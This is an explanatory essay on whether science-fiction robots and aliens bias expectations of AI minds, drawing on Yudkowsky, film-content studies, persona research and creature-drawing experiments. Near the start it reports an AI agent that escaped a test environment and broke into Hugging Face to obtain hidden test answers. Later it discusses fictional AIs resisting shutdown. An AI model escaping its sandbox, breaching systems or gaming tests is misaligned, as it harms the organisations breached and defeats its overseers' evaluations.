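# Do fictional alien minds bias our expectations of how AI will think?

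## The claim that fiction misleads us about AI minds

Writers invented thinking machines and intelligent aliens long before working artificial intelligence (AI) existed. Most of these characters are easy to understand because they hold grudges, fear death, fall in love or want territory. Critics, many of them AI researchers, argue that audiences attribute such motives to real AI and so expect the wrong things from it. Other writers think some of the stories are right about what matters most. The dispute is about AI as well as stories and audiences, because a film misleads its viewers about AI only if AI turns out to differ from the film's portrayal.

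The usual example is Skynet, the military computer network in James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984) and its sequels. In the second film, Skynet takes over American strategic defence, becomes self-aware on 29 August 1997, and fires missiles at Russia so that the Russian counterstrike will destroy its enemies at home. *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (Kellman and Bahr, 2026) describes how the film became a shorthand. A senior American general, Paul Selva, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" over autonomous weapons, and 22 July 2026 became "Skynet Day" after an AI agent running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Headlines called the agent rogue, but according to *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), it was after the hidden answers to the test it was taking.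 Someone with Skynet in mind would look for a machine that wanted to survive or conquer, rather than one cheating on a test.

### Yudkowsky's two arguments

The best-known version of the complaint comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky (2007) reports that when he brought up advanced AI, the other person responded by mentioning the Terminator, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots more than half the time. Nobody in these conversations mistook the stories for fact, but he objects that people used them in place of evidence.

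Fiction misleads us partly because storytellers choose events that make a good plot. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor. Bostrom says this may be much likelier than human heroes defeating robots, but it would be dull to watch. Yudkowsky thinks viewers can't fully correct for this by discounting whatever makes a good plot, because stories also lack probabilities. A novelist has to put one particular weapon in the hero's hand and can't, as a forecaster can, spread belief over many outcomes and admit ignorance. Yudkowsky parodies a story told with probabilities, in which the hero boards an alien ship with a titanium sword (30% probability), a crowbar (20%) or a black discus from the ruins of Stonehenge (45%).

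The post is most exact about when a possibility deserves attention. Evidence can be measured in bits, with each bit doubling the odds in favour of a hypothesis. Yudkowsky treats the scenario of *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people in capsules, as a 100-bit proposition, so the odds against it are roughly 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 before any evidence. After 98 bits of evidence the odds against it are down to 4 to 1, and it makes sense to ask whether the scenario is true. Eight more bits bring the odds to 64 to 1 in favour. The numbers are only illustrative, but the lesson is sound. Nearly all the evidence is needed to single out one detailed scenario from the alternatives, and anyone who starts by asking "will it be like *The Matrix*?" has skipped that step.

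Yudkowsky relies on anecdote to show how fiction affects viewers' thinking. He describes people who answered remarks about very smart AI by asking whether it hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, much as if the war had happened on another planet, though they had not hidden in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997. He also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. In an argument about whether linking brains to computers would raise intelligence, someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel who had such a link and did not seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character. These anecdotes are plausible, but they do not show how common the habit is or how much it changes people's expectations.

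The fallacy also has no direction, since treating a film as evidence is bad reasoning whether the film makes AI too human, too strange or, by luck, about right. Yudkowsky does make a claim about direction in *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), which argues that fictional aliens are often too human. The title is a term from science-fiction fandom, and he applies it to minds more than to bodies. A creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like a twentieth-century English speaker. He found the Americans in *Psycho* (1960) more alien than most of the aliens on television.

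According to Yudkowsky, a human brain is far too complicated to predict by working out its parts, so people predict one another by using their own similar brains to imitate the other person's anger or beliefs. He calls this empathic inference. It works when the two minds share the same machinery and fails without warning when they don't, since nobody can imitate an emotion that their own brain cannot produce. The artists who drew monsters carrying off girls in torn dresses found the girls attractive and treated this as a fact about the girls, without reasoning about what monsters find attractive. Yudkowsky doubts that willpower can remove the habit of judging other minds this way.

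Readers of *Humans in Funny Suits* raised fair objections in the comments. One said that a general warning against assuming aliens are like us is very weak advice unless it comes with a list of the features where the mistake is most likely. Others pointed out that writers have reason to keep aliens humanlike, since elaborate ones are expensive to film and hard to act. The makers of the series *Babylon 5* planned to have an actress play a male alien, but dropped the plan after viewers disliked the early result. A humanlike alien may therefore reflect a limited budget more than a lack of imagination.

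Blaming fiction is also difficult because empathic inference could produce both the humanlike robots on screen and viewers' expectation that AI will think like a human. If everybody thinks about other minds this way, audiences would make the same mistake without ever seeing a film.

### The defence of the Terminator comparison

People who worry about AI catastrophe have often tried to keep Skynet out of the discussion. On a podcast in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper told her host, Matthew Yglesias, that the real risk did not look much like *The Terminator*, and she mocked stories in which robots come to loathe humanity. The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) disagrees in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, arguing that the film and the serious worry both assume that people may eventually build AI more powerful than themselves and that this AI may not share their goals.

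The complaint about loathing is also wrong about the plot, as skluug shows from the scripts. In the first film, a soldier from the future explains that Skynet "saw all people as a threat". In the second, Skynet fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. Neither speech mentions hatred. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), likewise turns on the astronauts when they discuss shutting it down, which it sees as a danger to the mission. On this reading, killing people is an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps achieve another goal. In other stories the machines do hate people, and skluug names *The Matrix*, with its speech comparing humanity to a plague. skluug also concedes that time-travelling assassins are absurd and that the war between humans and machines is implausibly even, presumably because the film needs the humans to have a chance.

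A month later, Yglesias (2022) took up the argument in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He separates the android with the shotgun, who fills most of the screen time, from the offscreen nuclear attack, the only part that bears on AI risk. He says the films raise the right question in a believable setting, where rival armies cannot risk stopping work on such systems, though he does not call the films a serious treatment of the subject.

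The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had earlier criticized Skynet on quite different grounds. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), they argue that HAL and Skynet have a drive that belongs to primates. Intelligence helped individuals among our ancestors to dominate others, so people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, but intelligence alone no more produces that drive than horns do. AI never went through natural selection, so it had no need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun suggest that if we had descended from elephants or orangutans, we might not see the link between intelligence and dominance as inevitable.

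Both camps agree that Skynet acts to preserve itself, but they disagree about whether that makes it humanlike. If Skynet values survival for its own sake, the screenwriters have given a machine an animal's instinct. If it wants to survive only to do something else, a mind with quite inhuman aims might behave the same way. The speeches that skluug and Yglesias quote don't settle the matter, because nobody in them explains why Skynet wants to survive.

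The defence is convincing about Skynet's motive, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about evidence. The two premises still need separate arguments, because the film doesn't make them any more probable. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, takes this position and recommends treating such stories as illustrations rather than arguments. The story of King Midas illustrates how a wish can go wrong when it is granted literally. Asimov's "Liar!" shows how a simple rule can break down when a robot that must not harm people finds that both telling them the truth and hiding it will hurt them. The site also repeats a form of Bostrom's worry that better examples can't fix, which is that some dangerous scenarios would make poor films, so few people have heard of them.

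### Four links in the claim

"Fiction misleads us about AI" is really a chain of four claims, and each can be tested without the others:

1. The nonhuman minds in fiction are mostly humanlike.
2. Audiences take beliefs about minds from them.
3. Audiences apply those beliefs to real AI systems.
4. The beliefs are wrong.

Researchers can study what fictional characters want by reading a large sample of stories and recording the characters' motives, though the disagreement over Skynet shows that this takes judgement. Testing whether audiences absorb ideas from fiction and whether they apply them to AI requires surveys and experiments. These are separate questions, because a person may have firm ideas about killer computers and still treat the chatbot on their phone as a search engine. Whether the beliefs are wrong depends on how AI systems actually think, which can change.

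The whole claim is less likely to be true than any of its four parts. Someone who gives each part an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier parts are true, should give the whole claim about a 41% chance.

Evidence that people see AI as humanlike does not by itself show that fiction is responsible, because there are other possible causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several: the system talks, its tone sounds emotional, its designers give it eyes, and it does jobs that people usually do. The words people use for AI also matter, and experts too are prone to describing it in terms of intentions. A study of fiction's influence has to compare people who have watched or read different things, or show people some fiction and measure how their views change.

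### Too human or too strange

Yudkowsky and his critics mostly discuss one error, anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something without sufficient grounds. Psychologists often define the term more loosely. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, quotes a standard definition that covers any tendency to see human characteristics in nonhuman agents. Under that definition, even a correct judgement that some AI resembles people would count as a bias.

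The opposite error, anthropocentrism, gets less attention. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe people who hold AI to human standards without justifying the choice and treat the human way of having an ability as the only real way. One form of this, which they call mechanistic chauvinism, would be to accept that a program multiplies correctly but deny that it can multiply because it doesn't carry digits as a schoolchild does. Another is to take a failure as proof that a system lacks an ability when something incidental to the ability caused the failure.

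Fiction could also feed expectations of strangeness. Yudkowsky himself complains of conveniently incomprehensible aliens, who do whatever the plot needs for mysterious reasons. AI researchers have borrowed the shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. They draw it wearing a friendly mask to suggest that something inscrutable lies behind a polite chatbot. If the shoggoth is a bad picture of AI, fiction has misled some experts into expecting too much strangeness, the opposite of the error Yudkowsky warned about.

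"Alien" can describe three things about a mind, which need not go together: its capacities (what it can do, such as remember, plan or use tools), its inner workings (the processes by which it does these things) and its values, above all its final values (the things it pursues for their own sake). HAL's capacities are familiar, since it talks, reads lips and plots, but its ranking of the mission above the lives of the crew is less so. A machine might compute in ways no brain does and still care about honesty. Plenty of people with ordinary human brains have had values that their neighbours found monstrous.

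### Language models and their personas

The AI systems that most people now talk to are built on language models and made in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a program with a vast number of adjustable settings receives the beginning of a document and predicts what comes next. The training procedure adjusts the settings to improve the prediction, and repeats this across an enormous body of books, articles, computer code and web forums. Good prediction takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.

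A persona is the character a language model presents when it answers. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines it more technically as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that stay the same across everything one speaker writes. A person can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, provided their values stay the same. Working out who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict, which would explain why a model trained only on prediction learns many characters. These include fictional robots, since models also train on stories about AI.

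Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", have the model write the Assistant's lines, and adjust it towards the answers they prefer. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists the common methods: training the model on selected conversations, rewarding answers that get high scores from a second model trained on people's judgements, and training the model to match a written description of how the Assistant should behave.

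Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, infer that "the AI" could refer to two things. One is the network that makes the predictions, and they think it risky to attribute beliefs or goals to it. The other is the Assistant, which resembles a character in a story the network is writing, and whose beliefs and goals we can discuss as sensibly as Linda's. The question of whether an AI's values are alien may have different answers for the two. They leave open whether the network has aims of its own behind the character, as the shoggoth drawing implies, or merely runs the character as a computer runs a simulation. Anthropic's shorter summary, *The persona selection model*, adds that longer post-training might make future systems less like personas, and that the scale of post-training already grew substantially during 2025.

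## Studies of the fiction: what nonhuman characters want

Researchers have not quite recorded what nonhuman characters want across a large sample of stories. They have counted how many film robots stay loyal to their owners, how many aliens survive to the end and how often the machine is the villain, but they mention motives mostly as examples when discussing their results. The counts still correct some common impressions, and critics who read fewer works more closely provide some of the missing information about motives.

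### Robots and AI on film

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues (2021) examined 134 films rated above 5 on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and found 108 different robots. They recorded each robot's job, appearance, gender, intelligence and general behaviour, from good to evil. The intelligence scale ran from manually operated machines to self-aware ones, and few robots were near the lower end. Of the 74 humanoid robots, 68 could deal with people at close to a human level. Fifty-nine of the robots worked as servants or assistants, and 49 of those stayed loyal to their owners.

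Saffari and colleagues briefly discuss the desire to survive. They write that film robots, once intelligent enough, consider themselves living beings and want to go on living. They give examples but don't count how many robots have this motive. The examples suggest that counting would be hard, because a robot's motive can be disputed. They list HAL among the machines that turn on people in order to survive, whereas skluug reads the same scenes as HAL protecting the mission. They describe VIKI, the central computer in *I, Robot* (2004), as wanting to evolve, though VIKI says in the film that humans need protecting from themselves.

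In *Robots in movies*, Oliveira and Yadollahi (2024) studied the plots, human-robot relationships and robot abilities in 34 popular films and franchises with social robots, the kind that interact with people, and compared those abilities with those of real robots. Film-makers emphasised either a robot's extreme social skill or its violent and destructive motives, with the sociable robots slightly more common, and so humans and robots tended to be either friends or enemies. But describing a robot's motives as violent explains little about the mind behind them, because a robot might attack people because it is frightened, has been ordered to or wants to take over the planet.

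Counting words avoids some of these judgements. Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, collected 565 pages of plot synopses from 113 films about AI and used a program that groups passages with similar vocabulary. The largest group made up 27% of the text that the program could classify. Its typical words included "shoot", "gun", "door" and "truck", and the researchers named it "antagonist". They named the next largest group, with 22%, "support", though its typical words included "fight", "battle" and "destroy". Much of that text comes from *Star Wars*, where robots help humans who are at war. Friendly and hostile machines both appear in scenes of combat, so the vocabulary can't show what either kind wants. The percentages also measure amounts of text, so a franchise with many long synopses counts for more than a single film.

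The largest sample comes from the data newsletter Stat Significant. *How Often is AI Depicted in Movies* used a trained model to sort more than 24,000 Wikipedia film summaries by whether they included an AI character and whether it was a friend or foe. AI appears in nearly 15% of mainstream films this decade, and it is the villain about half the time, a share that has stayed steady for seventy years. The article reports no check of the model's labels against a human reader's, so the figure is rough, but it fits with the hand-coded studies. Someone who knew about AI only from films would have about as much reason to expect it to be helpful as hostile.

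Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) report a much more negative result in *SciFi-Benchmark*, which covers novels as well as films and television. They asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, recall each decision and invent alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions from 824 works. People then marked which actions they would want a machine to take, and the fictional machines' own choices matched these preferences only 21.2% of the time. WALL-E, who rescues a green sprout from a dead Earth, did well, while HAL did not.

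The low figure doesn't contradict the even split between helpers and villains, because it describes decisions rather than whole characters. A robot that is helpful for most of a film and then locks somebody in a cellar may enter the data only for the second act. The sample that matters is also small, since people labelled answers to only 51 of the questions. The language model also worked from memory, and by Sermanet and colleagues' own account it got Skynet wrong. It explained the nuclear strike as a way to preserve the planet, but in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. They reply that their purpose is to test modern AI on hard choices, and that an invented dilemma serves as well as a remembered one. That is fair, but the model's mistake about Skynet's motive makes the data a poor guide to what fictional machines want.

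### Aliens on film

Roncallo-Dow, Uribe-Jongbloed and Aguilar-Rodríguez (2021), in *We come in Peace! (Well, do they?)*, began with 514 films about aliens and coded the 138 feature films released between 2007 and 2017. They recorded each film's main topic, the kind of alien (such as a hostile life form, a friendly one, a body snatcher or a humanlike creature) and whether humans and aliens interacted, fought or did both. They could classify 135 of the films. The most common combination was conflict with a hostile life form, in 40 films, followed by a mix of interaction and conflict with humanlike aliens, in 10.

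Roncallo-Dow and colleagues conclude that hostile conflict remains the main theme. It is by far the most common, but it accounts for only 40 films, or 30% of those they could classify. As with the robots, the label "hostile" describes how the aliens treat humans without explaining why.

From a close reading of the films, they also argue that the more an alien looks like a person, the less the human characters fear it, because the characters assume it can talk. Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* is an odd but trusted colleague, while the creature in *The Thing* (1982) is something to destroy. If they are right, these films lead viewers to expect humanlike aliens to have familiar minds and strange-looking ones to be menacing. The insect-like refugees of *District 9* (2009) are among the exceptions. One of them reacts to an eviction notice as a person might, by swearing at the official serving it.

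The oldest of these counts began as a conference talk about biology. May Berenbaum, an entomologist at the University of Illinois, and Richard Leskosky, who worked in film studies there, wanted to know whether invaders from space resemble real species that invade new habitats. According to Scientific American's *Nothing Personal, You're Just Not My Type* (1995), they worked from *Keep Watching the Skies*, a guide to science-fiction films up to 1957. Of its 133 films, 67 had an extraterrestrial species. The aliens survived to the end in three of them. The invaders came alone or as a pair in 42 films, and more than six threatened the Earth in only 21.

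Successful invaders on Earth, such as bark beetles, tend to be small and fast-growing, with huge broods, a pattern ecologists call r-selection. The opposite pattern, K-selection, produces large animals that mature slowly and breed late, which helps them compete in a stable environment but makes them poor colonists. The typical film invader of the 1950s was closer to the K-selected pattern.

Berenbaum and Leskosky recorded deaths, numbers and reproduction, but not motives. Their result still offers some evidence about one motive, the wish to conquer. Aliens built like elephants set out to take over the world, which makes little biological sense, but film historians connect these films to recent memories of Nazi aggression and to fear during the Cold War. The writers seem to have taken the wish to conquer from the news and given it to their aliens regardless of the creatures' biology.

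### Aliens as human history

S. G. Djorgovski (2025), an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, thinks the same is true of nearly every alien that anyone has imagined. His examples in *Imagining the Alien* go back to the Greek gods, who dressed and quarrelled like their worshippers. In 1835 the newspaper *The Sun* reported that furry people with bat wings lived on the Moon. H. G. Wells meant *The War of the Worlds* partly as a comment on imperialism, and Djorgovski sees the invasion stories that followed it as wars of conquest, colonialism and slavery moved into space. He traces the monster in *Alien* (1979) further back, to the sabre-toothed tiger in the cave. He thinks this is because experience on Earth, among other humans, forms our minds and gives us little else to draw on when we imagine aliens.

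Djorgovski chose his examples, so we can't tell from them how common the pattern is, though the elephantine invaders of the 1950s fit it well. His idea of what would count as truly alien is also questionable. He admires the way Arthur C. Clarke's aliens changed. In *Childhood's End* (1953) they bring technology and want something in return. In *2001* they advance human evolution and ask for nothing, and in *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) an alien ship crosses the solar system without answering anyone. But people can be indifferent too, and they walk past most of the animals they meet.

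In *The Aliens Are Us* (2016), by Lichfield, Adams and Brooks, the journalist Gideon Lichfield argues that every story invites its readers to ask what they would do in the characters' place. Because readers are human, they will judge an alien by human values however strange the author makes it. Most authors are content with this and use aliens as stand-ins for enemy troops, minorities, parents or gods. The Idirans in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, for example, represent religious dogma, to give an atheist utopia an enemy.

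A few aliens are too strange for such roles, and Lichfield calls them "enigmatic black boxes". The Presger in Ann Leckie's *Imperial Radch* novels never appear in person and may not have motives in any human sense. The Ariekei in China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011) speak with two voices at once and don't recognise a recording of their own language as speech. Lichfield complains that neither writer tries to explore the aliens' inner lives, which leaves them unpredictable. This seems unfair to *Embassytown*, because much of its plot depends on certain Ariekei who badly want to learn to lie.

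He imagines a novel with alternating human and alien chapters in which neither side's values make sense in terms of the other's. He doubts anyone would want to read it, because the alien chapters might read like white noise.

In a response to the essay, communication researcher Aubrie Adams questions whether two categories are enough. An alien might behave like an animal or a microbe, seeking only to meet its basic needs and reproduce, and a human actor could not easily play that part. The scheme also leaves out values that readers can understand without sharing. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, describes the Weaver, a giant spider-like creature in Miéville's *Perdido Street Station*, which perceives all of reality as a web and acts to make the pattern more beautiful. People care about beauty too, but few would rank it so far above everything else. The reader knows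 the Weaver's final value and can see how far it is from ours, so the Weaver is neither a person in disguise nor a black box.

Although both essays complain about human projection, Djorgovski calls AI "effectively an alien intelligence", and Lonny J Avi Brooks, the other respondent to Lichfield, writes of machine intelligence advancing into an unknowable realm. Neither supports this with evidence from AI systems. People who have spent a long time noticing human projection may come to assume instead that nonhuman minds will be strange.

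### Four stranger minds

Djorgovski's exceptions include Stanisław Lem, the Strugatsky brothers and Ted Chiang, and Peter Watts's *Blindsight* also belongs among them. Their aliens differ a good deal in what they seem to want and in how much readers can learn about their motives.

In Lem's *Solaris* (1961), a single living ocean covers most of a planet, and generations of scientists have filled libraries with theories about it. Physical copies of people from the crew's pasts begin to appear on a research station. The narrator, Kris Kelvin, wakes to find a copy of the woman who killed herself after he left her. One of his colleagues supposes that the ocean found memories of these people in the crew's minds and used them like a recipe. Nobody learns whether the copies are a gift, an experiment or a kind of reflex. Kelvin becomes convinced that the ocean thinks, acts and has noticed the humans,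 and Matthews takes this as a sign that Lem allows it a form of intention we might relate to. Even so, a reader can finish the novel sure that the ocean has intentions without knowing what any of them are.

The Strugatskys' *Roadside Picnic* (1972) gives the reader even less evidence of what its aliens want. The visitors have come and gone before the book begins, leaving several Zones full of dangerous and marvellous objects that smugglers steal and scientists fail to explain. The title comes from a physicist in the book, who compares the visit to a picnic whose litter bewilders the animals that creep out afterwards. Djorgovski retells this with ants and crumbs and treats the visitors' lack of interest in humans as part of the plot, but in the novel it is only a guess. The same physicist mentions other theories, including one in which the visitors are still inside the Zones, studying us,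 and the objects are consistent with either explanation.

In Chiang's "Story of Your Life" (1998), seven-limbed aliens called heptapods spend months exchanging words with a linguist, Louise Banks, but the clue to how they think comes from physics. A ray of light bends when it passes from air into water. This can be explained step by step, with the light reaching the surface, slowing down and changing direction. It can also be explained by Fermat's principle, which says that light takes the quickest path between its starting point and its end point. Light travels faster in air, so the quickest path covers more of the distance there than a straight line would. Both explanations predict the same path, but the second requires knowing the destination from the outset.

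Humans find it natural to explain events step by step, but heptapods are aware of past and future together. They speak and act to bring about what they already know will happen, much as a couple at a wedding say words that every guest expects. A reader learns a lot about how heptapods think but little about what they value. When asked why they came, they say it was to observe, and then they leave without explanation.

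In the film version, *Arrival* (2016), the heptapods teach humans their language because they will need human help in three thousand years. This is only one adaptation, but its writers took aliens with no clear motive and gave them one familiar from human diplomacy.

Peter Watts's *Blindsight* (2006) combines a very strange mind with a familiar goal. A human crew meets an enormous object that calls itself Rorschach and chats in fluent English. The crew's linguist works out that Rorschach does not understand the conversation and is recombining patterns from human broadcasts. The creatures living inside it, the scramblers, solve problems faster than people do and seem to have no conscious experience. Yet their behaviour looks like self-defence. The narrator, Siri Keeton, reasons that an unconscious intelligence would take human speech, which constantly refers to the self, as a signal that wastes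 its effort and therefore as an attack. Watts gives readers reason to doubt Keeton, who can only infer what these minds are like. If Keeton is right, the scramblers' minds work very differently from ours, but they want to protect themselves, as every animal on Earth appears to.

None of these four minds has an identifiable final value that humans lack. Lem and the Strugatskys leave the values unknown, Chiang's aliens admit to curiosity, and Watts's seem to want to survive. A reader who took these books as a guide to AI would be ready for a machine that is hard to read or works in unfamiliar ways, but less ready for one that plainly and persistently wants something odd. The Weaver would better prepare them for that kind of machine.

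### Do stories need motives that readers can follow?

A simple explanation for all the humanlike characters is that stories don't work without them. Comments from readers of *Humans in Funny Suits* lend this some support. One reader recalled hearing both writers and readers advise against truly alien characters because an audience can't sympathise with them, and mentioned reviewers who found the characters in Greg Egan's *Diaspora* too alien. Another said the market for such characters is too small.

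The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a more interesting objection in the same discussion. He suggested that science-fiction writers may realise they will never create "real aliens" and sensibly concentrate on telling a good story. With no alien minds to study, the best they can do may be "hypothetical humans" who differ from us in one or two respects the writer wants to explore. His example was the middle part of Isaac Asimov's *The Gods Themselves*, about family life in a species with three sexes.

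If Aaronson is right, we can learn little about the limits of anyone's imagination from counting humanlike aliens, just as we can learn little about what children's writers believe about rabbits from counting the talking rabbits in their books. His objection applies less to audiences, because a viewer can pick up ideas about nonhuman minds from *Star Wars* whether or not George Lucas was trying to be realistic. One reply to Aaronson similarly argued that writers may have good reasons for their choices and their aliens can still illustrate a real bias.

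The storytelling explanation also needs narrowing, because *Solaris* and "Story of Your Life" have found plenty of readers even though their aliens are opaque. Both have a human narrator whose grief is easy to recognise. Kelvin mourns a woman he abandoned, and Banks tells the story to a daughter who will die young. Readers apparently need a character whose motives they can follow, but that character can be a human who is baffled by the alien. This also helps to explain why so many of the stranger aliens are black boxes, since readers see them only from outside.

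The demands of plot also can't explain why people imagine humanlike aliens when they aren't writing stories. Djorgovski recounts that Nikola Tesla, Thomas Edison and Guglielmo Marconi all believed they had detected radio signals from Mars, and that Marconi thought the Martians were sending the letter M in Morse code. Later scientists who searched the sky for radio messages had to assume that other civilisations want to announce themselves and would do it with mid-twentieth-century Earth technology. Their assumption is easier to justify than Marconi's belief, because a radio telescope can find only radio signals. The science writer Philip Ball, quoted in Vice's *Why do we always picture aliens as distorted humans?*, says that when we speculate about advanced extraterrestrials "we are really just talking about ourselves".

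Researchers have mostly counted films, which face the added pressures of budget and acting. Only the count by Sermanet and colleagues includes novels, and it relies on a language model's recall of them. Saffari and colleagues list the absence of written fiction and Japanese animation as limitations of their survey. In the sample used by Roncallo-Dow and colleagues, 112 of the 138 films came from the United States. Novelists face neither pressure, and all four of the stranger minds first appeared in print, so the counts probably make science fiction as a whole look more conventional than it is. The bias towards film matters less for judging what the public has absorbed, because far more people have encountered the Terminator than the scramblers.

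The causes that shape aliens in stories and scientific speculation are hard to separate, because novelists have to please readers and astronomers have to decide where to point their telescopes. Psychologists who study structured imagination, the tendency of newly invented things to keep the typical features of familiar ones, have removed most of those pressures by asking ordinary people to make up a creature from another planet.

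## Laboratory experiments: how people invent alien creatures and minds

Viewers who expect AI to think like a person may have learned this from films. On the common-cause explanation, they instead share a habit of mind with the screenwriters, such as Yudkowsky's empathic inference. Psychologists can't raise people without stories to find out which explanation is right, but they can ask students to invent something nonhuman and see how far it departs from what the students already know. They can also show some of the students other people's inventions first.

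### Animals from another planet

Thomas Ward, a psychologist at Texas A&M University, reported the best-known experiments in 1994. He asked students to imagine and draw an animal from another planet. Almost every creature had matching left and right sides, sense organs and limbs. Ward told some students to use their wildest imagination and not to worry whether anyone would believe in the animal, but their creatures had the same features. He named this tendency structured imagination. *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (Marsh, Ward and Landau, 1999) reports that in a later set of drawings, most creatures could move around but hardly any used propellers or jet propulsion, though either would have been easy to add.

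Students' accounts give some idea of where the familiar features come from. In another version of the task, 71 students drew a creature from a planet very different from Earth and then wrote down what had influenced them. Forty-five named at least one specific Earth animal. Only 19% of the statements mentioned other influences, such as science fiction.

The animals that students used most were generally the ones that come to mind first when somebody says "animal", but humans were an exception. When 30 other students each listed twenty animals, only one wrote down "human". Yet 12 of the 71 students who invented aliens based theirs on a human, more than on any other species. One possible reason is that people don't normally count themselves as animals, but do see themselves as one of Earth's species when thinking about life on other planets.

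Other students designed tools for intelligent aliens. Some learned that the aliens had no arms, legs or other limbs. Even so, 72% of this group started with particular Earth tools, compared with 64% of the students who knew nothing about the aliens' bodies. They then adapted the tool, often by replacing the handle with a mouthpiece or a harness. Similarly, Aaronson said that science-fiction writers take a human and change one or two things.

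The wording of the task matters more than Ward's first results suggest. In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) divided 105 students into three groups. They asked one group to draw an alien animal, another to draw an animal wildly different from those on Earth, and the last to draw a living thing. Students asked for a wildly different animal drew more unusual creatures, though most still resembled Earth animals. The drawings of a "living thing" varied most, and many lacked the standard features of animals.

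Dennis and Little (2017), in *The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation*, object that experiments like these prompt participants to use the knowledge whose influence they are supposed to measure. A student who draws eyes and legs may only be following the instruction to draw an "animal". Eyes and legs may also be good guesses, since an animal on any planet has to find food.

To avoid such prompts, Dennis and Little showed 113 students sets of four coloured blobs and asked them to draw another member of each set. Most often, students more or less copied one of the blobs. That was a reasonable answer to the question, so it is weak evidence about the limits of their imagination. Students who explained their thinking before and during the drawing more often produced imaginative answers that went beyond shape and colour, such as a drawing of a spaceship. Ward and Sifonis had also suspected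 that describing a creature before drawing it helped some of their students. People seem to think of familiar answers most easily, but they can think of less familiar ones with some effort.

### Copying from examples

Ward had noticed that students who started from a particular Earth animal drew less inventive creatures. Having an example in mind may limit what people invent, or less inventive people may just tend to start from examples. To find out which, Smith, Ward and Schumacher chose who would see examples (*Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, 1993). Of the experiments in this section, theirs comes closest to testing whether seeing invented aliens affects the aliens people then invent.

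In the first experiment, 94 students, tested in groups, had 20 minutes to draw as many new creatures as they could for an uninhabited planet just like Earth. Half the groups first spent 90 seconds looking at three example creatures, while the others sat quietly. The examples differed, but each had four legs, two antennae and a tail. Students drew about three creatures each, whether or not they had seen examples. Those who had seen examples gave antennae to 17% of their creatures, compared with 5% for the other students, and tails to 37%, compared with 15%. Four legs were only slightly more common, at 19% against 14%, a difference that could be due to chance. The same students also invented toys, and those who had seen examples again borrowed from them.

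The second experiment tested whether the effect wears off. Some of its 91 students drew creatures straight after seeing the examples, and others drew them 23 minutes later, after inventing toys. The average rate for the three features was 42% without the delay and 26% with it. But among students who saw no examples, the rate also fell, from 19% for those who drew creatures as their first task to 10% for those who drew them second. Smith and colleagues therefore could not attribute the drop to forgetting.

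Students might also have copied because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. In the third experiment, the experimenters split 80 students into four equal groups. One group saw no examples, and another saw examples without comment. The experimenters told a third group that the examples were among the best ideas people had produced and that similar ones would be preferable. They warned the last group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for ideas as different from them as possible.

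| Group | Average rate of the three example features |
|---|---|
| No examples | 16% |
| Examples, no comment | 25% |
| Examples, told to imitate | 44% |
| Examples, told to be different | 33% |

Students copied more when asked to imitate the examples, but asking them to be different did not reduce the copying. Smith and colleagues conclude that the copying was unintentional, because students who were already trying to imitate the examples should have shown the reverse pattern. With only 20 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the warning. The gap between the first two groups in the table was also only marginally significant, though students who heard the warning scored clearly higher than those who saw no examples.

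This suggests that warning audiences that science fiction is misleading may not protect them. But the effect is modest. In the first experiment, most of the creatures had no antennae, even when their inventors had just seen three examples with antennae.

### Does copying make people less original?

The finding that people copy examples is well supported. *Neural Representations of Conceptual Fixation during Creative Imagination* (Frith, Gerver and colleagues, 2022) describes a large body of research in which example images tend to constrain people's ideas. It is much less clear whether examples also make people less original.

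Richard Marsh, Joshua Landau and Jason Hicks repeated the creature experiment in 1996 and counted every feature in the drawings. Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012) explain in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* that, once again, students who saw examples borrowed the examples' legs, antennae and tails. But the borrowed parts replaced ordinary ones, such as noses and mouths. Rarer features, such as pouches, tentacles and propellers, appeared as often as before.

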